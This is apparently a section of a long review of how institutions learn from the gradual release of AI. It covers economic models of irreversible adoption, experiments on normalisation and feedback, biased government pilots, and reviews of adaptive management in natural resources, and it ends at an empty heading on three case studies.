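Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new, faster-improving one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest secondary education as a possible example, since it may be impossible to withdraw language models from schools even if they prove to harm learning.

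In this model, a sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds μ × λ × η × L. μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which disasters arrive if one is coming, η is the chance of being unable to switch back, and L is the resulting loss. If η were zero, a sector could adopt as soon as the new technology was more productive and switch back if disaster struck.

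As time passes without a disaster, the probability of disaster, μ, falls, and more sectors should adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance of being stuck with the technology. Twenty years without a disaster then reduce its probability from 20% to about 8%. Adoption should start slowly, speed up and finish in about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a later disaster would do more damage and a short delay matters less when the eventual gains are large.

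Those decades are not a forecast for AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the inputs are very uncertain. The reason for going slowly applies more generally, as does their finding that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. As a remedy, they suggest letting low-risk sectors choose freely while barring the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reached a different conclusion with a simple two-period model. A planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in the first period, sees whether evidence of harm emerges, and then chooses again. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals the share of society that has adopted it, so the planner learns nothing without some adoption.

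The table below applies this model to invented numbers. In each period, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. The planner values both periods equally. In the last column, the planner learns from research instead of from use, and the research has a 50% chance of detecting a real harm, however many people use AI.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption with no learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Learning by research, irreversible |
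|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full | Full | 58% | None |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% | None |
| 40% | None | Full | None | None |

With a 40% chance of harm, adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, so a planner who couldn't learn would refuse it. But if adoption is reversible, the planner can adopt fully, learn whether AI is harmful, and stop if it is. There is a 60% chance that AI is safe and yields a benefit of 1 in the second period, so the expected total is +0.4 and the early loss is worth accepting. If adoption is irreversible, society is stuck with AI even if it proves harmful, and the expected total from full adoption is −0.4.

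Reversibility is valuable even to an optimist. If the chance of harm is 30% and the planner learns by using the AI, the best plan is worth 0.8 times the benefit of a full period of safe AI when the planner can undo it, but only about 0.3 times otherwise. A society should therefore be willing to give up quite a lot to keep deployment reversible, for instance by maintaining the old system for a while after the new one arrives.

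Irreversibility does not always rule out learning by use. At 35%, the planner adopts AI in just under half of society, but would not adopt it at all without the chance to learn. At 30%, the planner adopts AI less widely than it would without that chance, when it would adopt AI everywhere. This matches Gans's general finding that, when adoption is irreversible, learning by use makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists bolder.

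In the last column, the planner always waits for the research and adopts AI in the second period if nothing bad has turned up. This is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's recommendation. Irreversibility matters a great deal in both models, but they differ in how society learns about a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that it learns at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, while Gans assumed that it learns only through adoption.

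Acemoglu and Lensman defended their assumption as a simplification that is "not unreasonable", since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also listed learning from early adoption as future work. Gans accepted that laboratory tests work well for things that behave the same way outside the laboratory, as many physical products do. But when people change their behaviour in response to AI, as pupils, teachers and social media users do, laboratory tests may miss the most important effects.

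Each assumption is right about some harms. Testers can find out before release whether a model helps people break into computer networks, so releasing it adds little to what they know and may do irreversible damage. But nobody can find out in a laboratory how a generation of pupils will study once every phone contains a tutor. A single rule to speed up or slow down AI as a whole therefore seems misguided. Acemoglu and Lensman's model is the better guide to harms that testers can find in advance, while Gans's is better for social effects that people can still undo.

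However, Gans's case for speed assumes that much of the learning loop works. In his reversible case, full adoption always exposes a harm within one period, and the planner then withdraws the technology at no cost. With the delays in the release example, eight more models would have been released before anyone acted. In the meantime, a planner who had seen no evidence of harm would wrongly become more confident that the technology was safe, and might expand its use.

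### Trials, speed limits and time for research

Models from 2025 and 2026 cover some of what these two leave out. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a limited test, in which a developer first releases an algorithm to part of the population and then either releases it to everyone or withdraws it. In the model, a larger test is more likely to reveal harm, but even a small one can be informative. Testing is worthwhile when uncertainty is high and the developer can reverse the release.

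Such a test is a small step in the number of people exposed, but it gives each of them the whole product, which is roughly the opposite of giving everyone a slightly better model every few months. It produces stronger evidence than in the school example, because participants experience the full effect and can be compared with people who don't have the product. It works less well for harms that spread beyond users, such as political polarisation or falling wages, which may not appear until many people have adopted the technology.

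In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, developers are more optimistic than society and bear only part of the harm, so they test on too many people and release some products that society would rather withdraw. Taxes on harm don't fully solve this when the regulator can't tell what developers believe. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a two-stage policy, in which the regulator first decides whether a product needs a test and then uses the results to decide whether the developer may release it.

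Koh and Sanguanmoo allowed for learning both by doing and by waiting, in a setting where a company can expand a technology but never shrink it. They proposed an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives and imposes no penalty below it. They proved that this gives society the best worst-case outcome, whatever the company privately learns and across a range of company preferences. Roughly, a company that expands more slowly than the cap allows does so because it might soon learn something that would make it want to stop, and society benefits from that caution too.

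This is a strong argument for controlling speed directly, at least if the regulator has a reasonable idea of the risks and can see how far the company has gone. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. A limit in the wrong place could be useless or very damaging.

The regulator also needs evidence it can trust. Buhai, in *Real Option AI*, modelled a firm that chooses between cheap, reversible patches and costly changes of direction, and controls how often the public sees information about performance and safety. When controlling this timing costs the firm little, its best strategy includes going silent at delicate moments. This undermines the rule that no news is good news, found in the models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans, because a quiet year should reassure people much less if the firm decides when news comes out.

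*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes state hazard, which builds up every month that a model of a given capability exists, from step hazard, which comes from each advance in capability. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Delay therefore increases the total hazard unless people use the time to make the models safer. Dividing one advance into four doesn't reduce its total step hazard unless people learn something between the steps that makes the next one safer.

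Gan's numerical scenario relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 75% if development goes at full speed. In one policy that Gan examines, a lab stops advancing its models, puts all its computing power into safety research, and then resumes development at the original pace. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, that pace later requires a smaller share of it, and the lab can keep the rest for safety. This reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, but customers lose all the value of AI services over the first two years and 13% of it over five years.

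Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so the 8% is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The policy differs from iterative deployment because its protection comes from research during a pause, and the model includes no learning from customers.

*Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), a working paper published by the Inter-American Development Bank, models the argument that spreading out shocks helps even if nobody learns from them. In the model, workers who lose routine jobs to AI join a queue for retraining, which can take only a limited number at a time. If firms adopt AI faster, the same displaced workers join the queue over a shorter period, and some give up and leave the labour force for good. Firms ignore the queue they create, so they adopt AI faster than is best for society. More training places would raise the best speed of adoption, so a country could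 prepare for faster adoption without knowing exactly which jobs will disappear.

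## Experiments on gradual change and on government pilots

Models of gradual release mostly assume that somebody will notice evidence of harm and respond sensibly. Psychologists have tested how well people do this in the laboratory, and policy scholars have studied what governments do with their own trial results. Both kinds of evidence are indirect. Laboratory volunteers usually work alone, without the staff, records and political opponents that a legislature has, and a government pilot starts with an authority that wanted to run it.

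### A slippery slope that did not replicate

One worry is that people will accept a change in small steps that they would refuse all at once. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported experiments that seemed to confirm this.

In the first experiment, 76 people played a role like an auditor's. They saw photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, so they gained from approving high ones. But a computer checked one round in ten at random and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate outside that range.

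For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, they rose by about 40 cents a round to $14. Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds, but the gradual group approved 52% of them and the other group only 24%.

This result should no longer count for much. In a statement dated February 2025, Bazerman says he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He reports that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original results. He also says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from. FORRT's register of replications, *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*,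 lists one failed attempt for this paper and no successful ones.

The claim that the public won't notice or react to gradual change across a series of AI releases needs better evidence than a study that failed to replicate, although the failed replication doesn't disprove slippery slopes.

### Standards that shift with what people see

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence, though it points in a slightly different direction. It reports seven studies with between 21 and 91 Harvard students in each. In the first, students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the rest, that share fell in stages from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these students began to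 call dots blue that they had earlier classified as not blue.

The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rare, students saw more of the neutral faces as threats. In another study, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected proposals for experiments. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

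Neither warning the students that blue dots would become rarer nor telling them to stay consistent prevented the shift. When Levari and colleagues also offered $10 to each of the five most consistent students, the shift persisted but was about 30% smaller than in students who had received no such instruction.

People worry more about AI harms becoming common than becoming rare. One of Levari and colleagues' studies, with 22 students, tested what happens when something becomes more common. When blue dots rose from 6% to 50% of the total, the students became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. If teachers behave similarly, a teacher who rarely sees machine-written essays might query anything that reads oddly, but query only blatant cases once half the class is using chatbots. The number of queries would then understate the growth in machine-written work.

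This is a problem for any release that changes what people see every day, but small steps may not make it worse. In a study of 37 students, Levari and colleagues reduced the share of blue dots gradually for some and all at once for others. Judgements shifted by almost exactly the same amount in both groups, though with so few students, one shift could have been up to a third larger than the other, but not twice as large. The gradual decline took only 150 trials, and the students then judged 450 more dots at the new level, so the study is better evidence about where people's standards settle than about what they notice during a change.

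Later work has reproduced the effect with colours. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (2024) also found it in judgements about which symptoms count as illness, though the effects were small.

Levari's students never learned whether their answers were right, and such feedback can affect how people respond when targets become rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications on visual search, the kind of task that airport baggage screeners and radiologists do. When targets are rare, searchers become less willing to report one, which is roughly the opposite of what Levari found. In some experiments, the share of targets they miss rises from 10% to 30% or 40%. The bias was stronger when searchers were told after every trial whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of this feedback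 confirmed that there was nothing to find. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average effect across studies may be too high.

In tasks more like Levari's, where people classify one item at a time, feedback can reverse the direction of the error. Expertise does little to prevent this. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on identifying cancerous blood cells in which feedback made both experts and novices more reluctant to report rare cases.

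An AI regulator could make either mistake. If it never finds out what happened after it dismissed a complaint, its idea of a serious complaint could shift with the mix of complaints it receives. A security team that investigates thousands of alerts, and learns each time that the alert was harmless, could miss the rare real attack. Unlike a student in an experiment, an institution can guard against these mistakes by writing down its criteria and reclassifying a fixed set of old cases each year. Researchers have also found that people are readier to report rare targets after a short burst of searches with many targets and feedback. A regulator could do something similar by mixing cases with known answers into its reviewers' work.

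### When surprise fades and remedies take time

Frances Moore, an environmental economist, and colleagues studied normalisation outside the laboratory in a 2019 paper, *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*. They compared more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States with local temperatures. People posted about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but they did so less if similar temperatures had occurred there in recent years. Moore and colleagues estimated that an unusual temperature stops attracting comment after about five years of repeated exposure, and that people's sense of normal weather is based mainly on the period between two and eight years earlier.

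They also measured the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures continued to make people's posts more negative even after people had stopped remarking on the weather, so they seem to have been no happier with it. This is a problem for a government that relies on complaints, as Lindblom's mutual adjustment does, because silence could mean either that people have adapted or that they have given up complaining.

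This evidence is observational, since Moore and colleagues could not assign heatwaves to counties at random. People who post on Twitter are not typical of the public. The five-year estimate is for weather, and people may get used to AI at a different rate. Weather services also have temperature records to check after the public has lost interest, but a school that kept no samples of pupils' writing from before chatbots has no such record.

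Noticing a change is not enough if remedies take time to work. In 1989 John Sterman, a management scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an experiment in which teams of four ran a beer supply chain in a game, playing a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week the players filled the orders they received and placed their own, which took several weeks to arrive. Every case in stock cost 50 cents a week, and every case owed to a customer cost $1.

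Customers' demand changed only once, from four cases a week to eight. Even so, most teams went through a severe shortage followed by a huge surplus. In the 11 games that Sterman analysed, with 44 players, the average cost was about ten times what a well-tuned version of a simple ordering rule would have achieved. Players gave beer that was already on its way only about a third as much weight as beer in stock, so they kept ordering more to fix a shortage that their earlier orders would have fixed. Afterwards, many blamed wild swings in customer demand, which had not happened.

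Demand changed suddenly in the game, so it is evidence about delay, not gradual change. It suggests that an institution could respond to an AI harm and still learn the wrong lesson. For example, an education ministry might pay to retrain teachers, see no improvement by the next term, and ban chatbots just as the retraining was starting to work. It would then probably credit the ban for the improvement. Sterman's players had a harder job than most officials in that they could not talk to one another or see the whole chain. However, the rules of the game stayed the same, whereas AI models change while a remedy is still taking effect.

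### Pilots in places where they are likely to succeed

Governments can learn about a policy's effects by trying it in a few places first. China has done this on a larger scale than almost any other country. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang used government documents to identify more than 600 experiments since 1980 in which central ministries tried out policies in selected localities before deciding whether to adopt them nationally.

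More than 80% of the experiments took place in localities richer than average. Wang and Yang attribute much of this to incentives that differ between levels of government. An official whose career benefits from a successful experiment has a reason to run it where success is likely, even if the country would learn more from a typical place. Local politicians with a chance of promotion also put extra resources into making the experiment work. Other localities did not match this effort when the policy became national.

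Suppose a job-training scheme raises employment by 2 percentage points in an average county. A ministry pilots it in a rich county, where more employers are ready to hire, which adds 1 point, and an ambitious mayor supplies extra staff, which adds another 2. Employment rises by 5 points in the pilot, but by only 2 when the ministry extends the scheme to the whole country. A ministry that understood why the pilot did better could correct for the bias. Wang and Yang found that the central government did not fully correct for it, so the bias affected which policies it adopted and how well they worked.

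A ministry can have good reasons to start a scheme in a favourable place. If the scheme fails in a rich county with extra staff, it will probably fail elsewhere, and the ministry can drop it before spending much on it. But the ministry would be wrong to treat success there as equally informative about other places.

China's political system gives local officials unusually strong reasons to please the centre, but the problem also occurs elsewhere. Huitema, Jordan and colleagues (2018), in *Policy experimentation*, describe an earlier study by Ian Sanderson of pilots under Britain's New Labour governments, which strongly favoured evidence-based policy. Sanderson found that ministers mostly wanted to showcase approaches they already preferred. Their pilots also received extra resources, so they were not very representative of the conditions ordinary services would face in carrying out the policy.

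Trials of AI could easily have the same flaw. A company that gives early access to its keenest customers, and sends engineers to help them, will learn only how AI works for enthusiastic customers who have that help. The same applies to a ministry that tests AI tutors in schools that volunteer, or to a regulator that issues permits for AI pilots only in well-run cities. In principle, the ministry could fix this fairly simply by choosing schools at random, including struggling ones, and giving them only the support it could afford to give every school. It would also need to record results before introducing the tutors. *What is successful policy experimentation?* (Mattocks, 2025) lists evidence measured against a baseline among the basic features of a successful experiment. The difficulty is political, because a minister who has announced an AI programme may not want to find out how it performs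 in the worst schools.

### What decision-makers make of the results

A fair trial can still have no effect if the people with authority ignore it. McFadgen and Huitema (2017) tested this in *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, using Dutch experiments in adapting to climate change, most of them about water.

One of these experiments, De Kerf, ran from 1997 to 2003 on the coast of North Holland. Its organisers cut through the front row of dunes to test whether natural processes could restore the landscape behind them without making the coast less safe. The experiment achieved its goals, and the approach became part of national coastal policy, although budget cuts ended the monitoring. This is close to a full learning loop, but it took years and depended on the problem changing slowly.

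McFadgen and Huitema sent a survey to 510 council members and heads of policy departments in the areas where the experiments had taken place, starting with council members responsible for the environment. Of the 164 who replied, only 59% had heard of the experiment in their own area. Those who had rated the experiment from 1 to 5 on how believable it was, how relevant it was to policy and how fairly it had treated different interests. The survey produced 74 usable sets of answers about 14 experiments.

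McFadgen and Huitema sorted the experiments into three designs. In a technocratic experiment, experts work separately from policymakers and present their findings at the end. A boundary experiment is open to officials, residents and other interested groups, and uses both local and scientific knowledge. In an advocacy experiment, the organisers, usually policymakers, have already defined the problem and use the experiment to build support for their approach.

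| Design | Experiments | Usable answers | Credibility | Relevance | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | 5 | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Boundary | 3 | 15 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Advocacy | 6 | 35 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The technocratic experiments came last on all three measures, although McFadgen and Huitema had expected decision-makers to find them the most credible. This suggests that a government testing AI in hospitals, for example, might persuade more people by involving nurses and patients from the start than by leaving the trial to a panel of computer scientists.

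But the numbers are small, and a bad experiment can impress decision-makers. Advocacy experiments did surprisingly well even on legitimacy, and McFadgen and Huitema suggest this may be because nobody in those areas was objecting. Respondents also rated an experiment higher if their own organisation had initiated it. If an AI company and a friendly ministry ran a trial together, outsiders would learn very little from how satisfied the two were with it.

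Above all, the survey measured opinions rather than decisions. The best evidence on decisions that McFadgen and Huitema could find was *Social Experimentation and Public Policymaking* (2003), in which David Greenberg, Donna Linksz and Marvin Mandell examined the political effects of five US social experiments. Such experiments usually assign people at random to receive a new policy or not, so they show what the policy caused much better than an ordinary pilot does. Yet Greenberg and colleagues found that political considerations came first, with no indication that the results had been decisive in whether governments adopted the policies.

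This result suggests that better measurement of AI's effects would not be enough to make governments act. In these cases, researchers had already done the hard work of attributing effects to causes, but the evidence did not settle what happened next. Five cases can't establish a general rule, though, and results can matter without being decisive. A finding may gradually change what officials consider reasonable, and a later government may act on it without remembering where the idea came from.

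Huitema and colleagues also cite research showing that political priorities can change while an experiment is running, so its results address the concerns of an earlier period. They report Greenberg and colleagues' view that experiments work best when one decision-maker has clear goals, a short list of well-understood options and enough time to wait for the results. A school district choosing between two AI tutors might meet these conditions. A legislature deciding what to do about general-purpose AI meets hardly any of them, because its members want different things, the options keep changing, and the model in the trial may be obsolete before the results arrive.

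All of these trials began because a public body had a question, whereas an AI release begins because a company has a product, and the company usually chooses the date and the first users. There may be no comparison group and no official responsible for finding out what happened. In these respects, governments should find it harder to learn from releases than from pilots. But releases are more visible. Two in five of the Dutch decision-makers who replied had never heard of an experiment in their own area, while almost all education officials must have heard of ChatGPT. A release may therefore be better than a pilot at getting an institution's attention, even if it provides less evidence about what the institution should do.

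## Reviews of adaptive management in natural resources

Agencies that manage fisheries, forests and rivers have to make similar decisions year after year. Since the 1970s, ecologists have urged them to treat those decisions as experiments, an approach called adaptive management. Few other attempts to get public institutions to learn deliberately from their own actions have lasted as long. Reviewers who have tried to count how often agencies use adaptive management have found that it is talked about much more than it is practiced.

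### The management cycle

Suppose an agency looks after ten lakes where an invasive water plant called hydrilla is spreading. Adaptive management would take the agency through six steps:

1. It agrees on a measurable objective with the anglers, boat owners and residents who use the lakes, such as keeping hydrilla off four-fifths of each lake.
2. It lists its options: do nothing, spray herbicide, wash visiting boats, or both spray and wash.
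3. Its scientists write down rival models and what each one predicts. If the plant regrows from tubers in the mud, washing boats will make no difference. If boats keep bringing it back, sprayed lakes will fill up again unless the boats are clean.
4. The agency acts in a way that can tell the models apart, by spraying all ten lakes but washing boats at only five.
5. Staff measure the plant's spread every year, using the same method at every lake.
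6. The agency compares the results with the predictions, adjusts its plan and starts again.

Suppose the agency starts by giving each model a 50% chance, and the first year's results are twice as probable if boats are to blame as they would be under the other model. The chance that boats are to blame rises to about 67%. A second year of equally strong evidence raises it to 80%, and a third to about 89%. No single year proves much, so an agency that judged each year separately might never act. Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, recommend this kind of Bayesian updating because it carries forward what managers have already learned.

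*Adaptive Management* (Williams, Szaro and Shapiro, 2009), a technical guide for the US Department of the Interior, divides the process into nine steps, five of which come before the first decision. The guide warns that many managers think they are doing adaptive management when they only monitor a policy and occasionally change it, which can make things worse. Managers also tend to expect quick, cheap results, but slow, expensive ones are more likely.

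By this standard, the iterative deployment that OpenAI described in 2023 was not adaptive management, because OpenAI named no measurement that would make it change its plans.

Even the full cycle of adaptive management may be too slow. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, compared the approach with laboratory experiments and with trial and error. He thought it could support strong conclusions about causes, but perhaps not in time to help anyone predict or control the system.

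### From thousands of articles to thirteen projects

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, made the best-known count of adaptive management projects described in journal articles. In October 2011 they searched a large database of journals for articles with "adaptive management" in the abstract or keywords, or both words in the title. They removed articles from unrelated fields, kept those in which adaptive management was prominent, and read them to see which described real projects.

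| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Articles matching the search | 6,962 |
| Articles in relevant fields, such as ecology and fisheries | 1,336 |
| Articles that gave adaptive management a prominent place | 316 |
| Articles that claimed to practise it | 61 |
| Separate projects in those 61 articles | 54 |
| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that also compared results with an explicit model | 13 |

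The abstract describes the last 13 projects as the only ones with published monitoring data, which doesn't quite match the 27 in the results. By Westgate and colleagues' own scoring, only four of the 13 clearly completed all six steps: the US duck-hunting rules, the reintroduction of a New Zealand bird called the hihi, the restoration of sand-mined land in Australia, and the monitoring of conservation schemes on British farms. Only three of the 13 tackled truly large-scale problems, and few lasted more than a decade.

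By these counts, researchers recommend adaptive management far more often than they publish examples of it. Dividing 13 by 1,336 gives about 1%, but this is not the success rate of adaptive management, because most of the 1,336 articles did not report an attempt at it.

The reviews are weaker evidence of how often agencies practise adaptive management. Westgate and colleagues expected that some good examples, especially in fisheries, appear only in books and agency reports. Other managers may run experiments without calling them adaptive management. Fifty-eight articles described projects that were still starting up, and some of these may have produced results later. But the published record could also look better than actual practice, because an agency that abandons an experiment halfway has little to publish.

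Two other reviews found a similar pattern. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Adaptive Management Approaches*, McFadden, Hiller and Tyre (2011) found 96 articles in eight leading journals from 2000 to 2009 with a substantial discussion of adaptive management. Only 13 described managers who had acted, monitored the outcome and used it in their next decision, or who had improved an existing programme.

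For *Adaptive management* (2012), Rist, Campbell and Frost read 187 papers from 2009, 15 of which reported applying the method. On average, those 15 covered fewer than five of the eight components that Rist and colleagues looked for. They most often left out participation by people outside the agency and repetition of the cycle, though some projects were too new to have repeated it. The three reviews drew on overlapping literature, so they don't independently confirm one another.

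### Experiments that never began

Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, counted how often adaptive management failed in more than 100 cases, from restoring endangered desert fish to protecting the Great Barrier Reef. Carl Walters had helped found the field with his fishery models of the 1970s, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures. He reported that in most cases nobody put an experimental programme into practice, and that the few programmes that did go ahead had serious problems with monitoring.

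Walters traced most of the failures to three institutional problems that better ecological models would not have solved. Agencies lacked the resources for the extra monitoring that large experiments require. Decision-makers were unwilling to admit they were uncertain which policy was best. And the programmes lacked leaders willing to do the hard work of planning and running something new and complicated.

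His definition of failure is strict, since an agency can learn something without running an experiment. But he was no more optimistic in a later comment, published in Sustainable Fisheries UW's *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*. He estimated that roughly 10 of 50 attempts to persuade agencies to experiment had led to some change in policy. The agency took the results seriously and changed its management because of them in only a few cases, all of which had closely involved fishers or other affected groups.

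Walters was responding to a study in which researchers changed the fish populations of 24 lakes with the involvement of recreational anglers. Anglers who took part retained more ecological knowledge and were more likely to change their beliefs about stocking lakes with fish. But he did not think participation was enough. In California, for example, the public had plenty of say in where to put marine protected areas, but there was little commitment to the monitoring that would show which areas worked.

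### Geese and the limits of knowing

*Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, by Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, reviewed 65 papers on wildlife and sorted the obstacles in them into 16 kinds. Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73% came from the management process, including vague objectives, lack of money, high staff turnover and poor communication. Another 14% came from laws and institutions, and 13% from the ecosystem, such as floods that ruin an experiment. These figures reflect how often papers mentioned an obstacle, not how much damage it did. The share for the management process was also likely to be large because 11 of the 16 kinds concerned that process.

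A less common obstacle can still do a lot of harm, as the case of the barnacle goose shows. Over three or four decades, the species went from threatened to the most abundant goose in Europe. Its legal protection still prevents managers from setting a goal of reducing its numbers, even though hunters may shoot much rarer geese. Managers knew that the population had grown and how this affected farmers, but they had no authority to change the rule, so more monitoring would not fix this drift.

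Månsson and colleagues suggest writing triggers into law, such as a population size at which management must change. Officials then have to act once a trigger is reached, and everyone knows in advance what will happen. A legislature could try something similar with AI by requiring the education ministry to revise its coursework rules once audits find machine-written text in, say, a tenth of essays. It would be hard to choose a trigger that stays meaningful after several more generations of models.

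Månsson and colleagues also worry that learning step by step may be too slow when an ecosystem changes quickly. Managers who spend years studying the effects of too many geese may act too late to prevent the damage. If several decades were not enough to change the rules on geese, institutions will find it very hard to keep up with AI unless they decide in advance what they will do.

### What institutions reward

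Johnson and Pine argue that the deeper cause of these failures is that officials often have good reasons, from their own point of view, to avoid learning.

A manager who wants to run a real experiment must admit to not knowing which policy is best, publish predictions that may turn out wrong, and wait years for the results. If the results are bad, critics can use the published predictions as evidence against the manager. Agencies tend to reward stability and correct procedure. Over time they promote people who are good at avoiding conflict, and those people go on to run the agency. A change of government or an alarming news story can also undo the rules that managers had agreed on.

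The typical programme is adaptive in name only. Nobody writes down competing hypotheses, monitoring is underfunded, and no rule specifies what will change if the results are disappointing. Years later, managers have data but haven't learned from it.

Outside groups can also resist learning. On the Missouri River, a committee authorised by Congress gave states, tribes and other interested parties a formal say in plans to recover endangered species, but some of them also worked outside the committee to limit what the recovery programme could do. Scientists also have little reason to push for adaptive management. Westgate and colleagues found that the 61 articles that claimed to practise it were not cited significantly more often than other articles from the same journals.

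Johnson and Pine base their argument on experience and examples. They don't compare agencies that face similar problems but reward different behaviour, so incentives may matter less than they think. But their explanation fits the fact that very different programmes fail in similar ways. It also implies that telling officials about the benefits of learning won't achieve much by itself.

They propose that agencies train their staff in decision science and appoint a decision analyst, someone without a policy agenda who keeps the process moving. They also want agencies to reward managers for changing course when the evidence calls for it. Each programme would keep a running record of its objectives, predictions, actions and results, so that knowledge is not lost when staff leave. A school system could start such a record for AI quite cheaply, and it would also serve as a fixed baseline.

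Even good programmes mostly learn how to adjust their actions. Johnson and Pine say these programmes rarely reconsider whether they have the right objectives, and even more rarely whether the right bodies are in charge. A company could likewise become very good at patching its models without anyone reconsidering how quickly it releases them.

### Seven questions to ask first

Johnson and Pine also want agencies to answer seven screening questions in writing before they call a programme adaptive management. If any answer is no, the agency should consider a different method. The questions are about natural resources, but they apply fairly easily to AI releases:

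1. Does the decision-maker have legal authority over the problem? A developer can decide when to release its model, but a school district can decide only whether to use it.
2. Will the decision come up repeatedly? Releases do, although one model differs from the next more than one hunting season does.
3. Can the people affected compromise enough to agree on measurable objectives? They might agree to reduce losses from AI-assisted fraud, but probably not on how many jobs to give up for faster growth.
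4. Can someone list the possible choices? A developer can choose between delay, limited access and full release, while a legislature has far more options.
5. Can scientists model the likely effects and quantify the main uncertainties? They can do this for an AI tutor's effect on test scores, but not for every use of a general-purpose model.
6. Can monitoring test the predictions and measure progress? Developers hold most of the records of how people use their models, so a regulator would need access to these or data of its own.
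7. Can later decisions change in response to the results? They can if the model runs on its developer's own computers, but not if it is open-weight.

A hospital deciding which scans to let an AI read could probably answer yes to all seven questions, but a government deciding how to respond to AI in general could not, mainly because companies and other countries make so many of the important decisions.

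*Adaptive management for a turbulent future* (Allen, Fontaine and colleagues, 2011) similarly argues that adaptive management suits only problems where both uncertainty and control are high. With AI, uncertainty is high, but no single institution has much control. Johnson and Pine add that it is a poor fit when uncertainty is "deep", meaning that people don't know what they don't know. Institutions may therefore learn a good deal from AI releases about particular uses, but much less about the technology's overall direction.

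### The case for continuing to try

Defenders of adaptive management can point to a few programmes that clearly work. Westgate and colleagues credit the duck-hunting programme with answering questions that managers could not have answered any other way. Even the hihi project produced useful information after its first attempt to reintroduce the bird failed. Westgate and colleagues also describe the number of effective projects as small but increasing, although the evidence for growth is thin. Most of the articles they found were from the previous ten years, but more articles don't necessarily mean more effective projects, and McFadden and colleagues found no clear trend in the share of articles that reported putting the method into practice.

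Managers may be more likely to carry out an adaptive management programme if they start from a decision they have to make. McFadden and colleagues compared two schools of adaptive management. One first tries to build a shared understanding of the whole ecosystem, using complex models and experiments. The other starts from the managers' decision and builds only the models needed to make it. Managers had carried out the programme in 7 of the 23 articles from the decision-focused school, but in only 5 of the 46 from the other. The numbers are small, and sorting the articles required judgement. But it seems sensible for an institution to start with a decision it has to make anyway, such as whether to renew a contract for an AI tutor, rather than try to understand all the effects of AI on education.

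Defenders also argue that adaptive management's poor record means little without a comparison. Management that doesn't try to learn fails too, but its failures are harder to see because often nobody has written down its goals. Westgate and colleagues argue that no other approach is clearly better, and that trial and error can look better only if it hides how uncertain managers are.

This is a reasonable argument, but nobody in these reviews had tested it. Of the 15 applications that Rist and colleagues found, nine were claimed as successes, one was reported as a failure, and five had no stated outcome. None included a comparison with what ordinary management would have achieved. Conservation practitioners acknowledged a similar gap in the Conservation Measures Partnership's *Conservation Standards Effectiveness & Impact Learning Initiative* (2021). They looked for evidence because many people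 assumed that adaptive management makes conservation more effective, but little robust evidence supported this.

A fair test would assign similar lakes or forests to either adaptive or ordinary management and compare the results and costs after several years. The 24-lake study compared different ways of involving anglers, which shows that researchers can experiment on management methods as well as on fish.

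## Three cases: duck hunting rules, Glen Canyon Dam and northern cod

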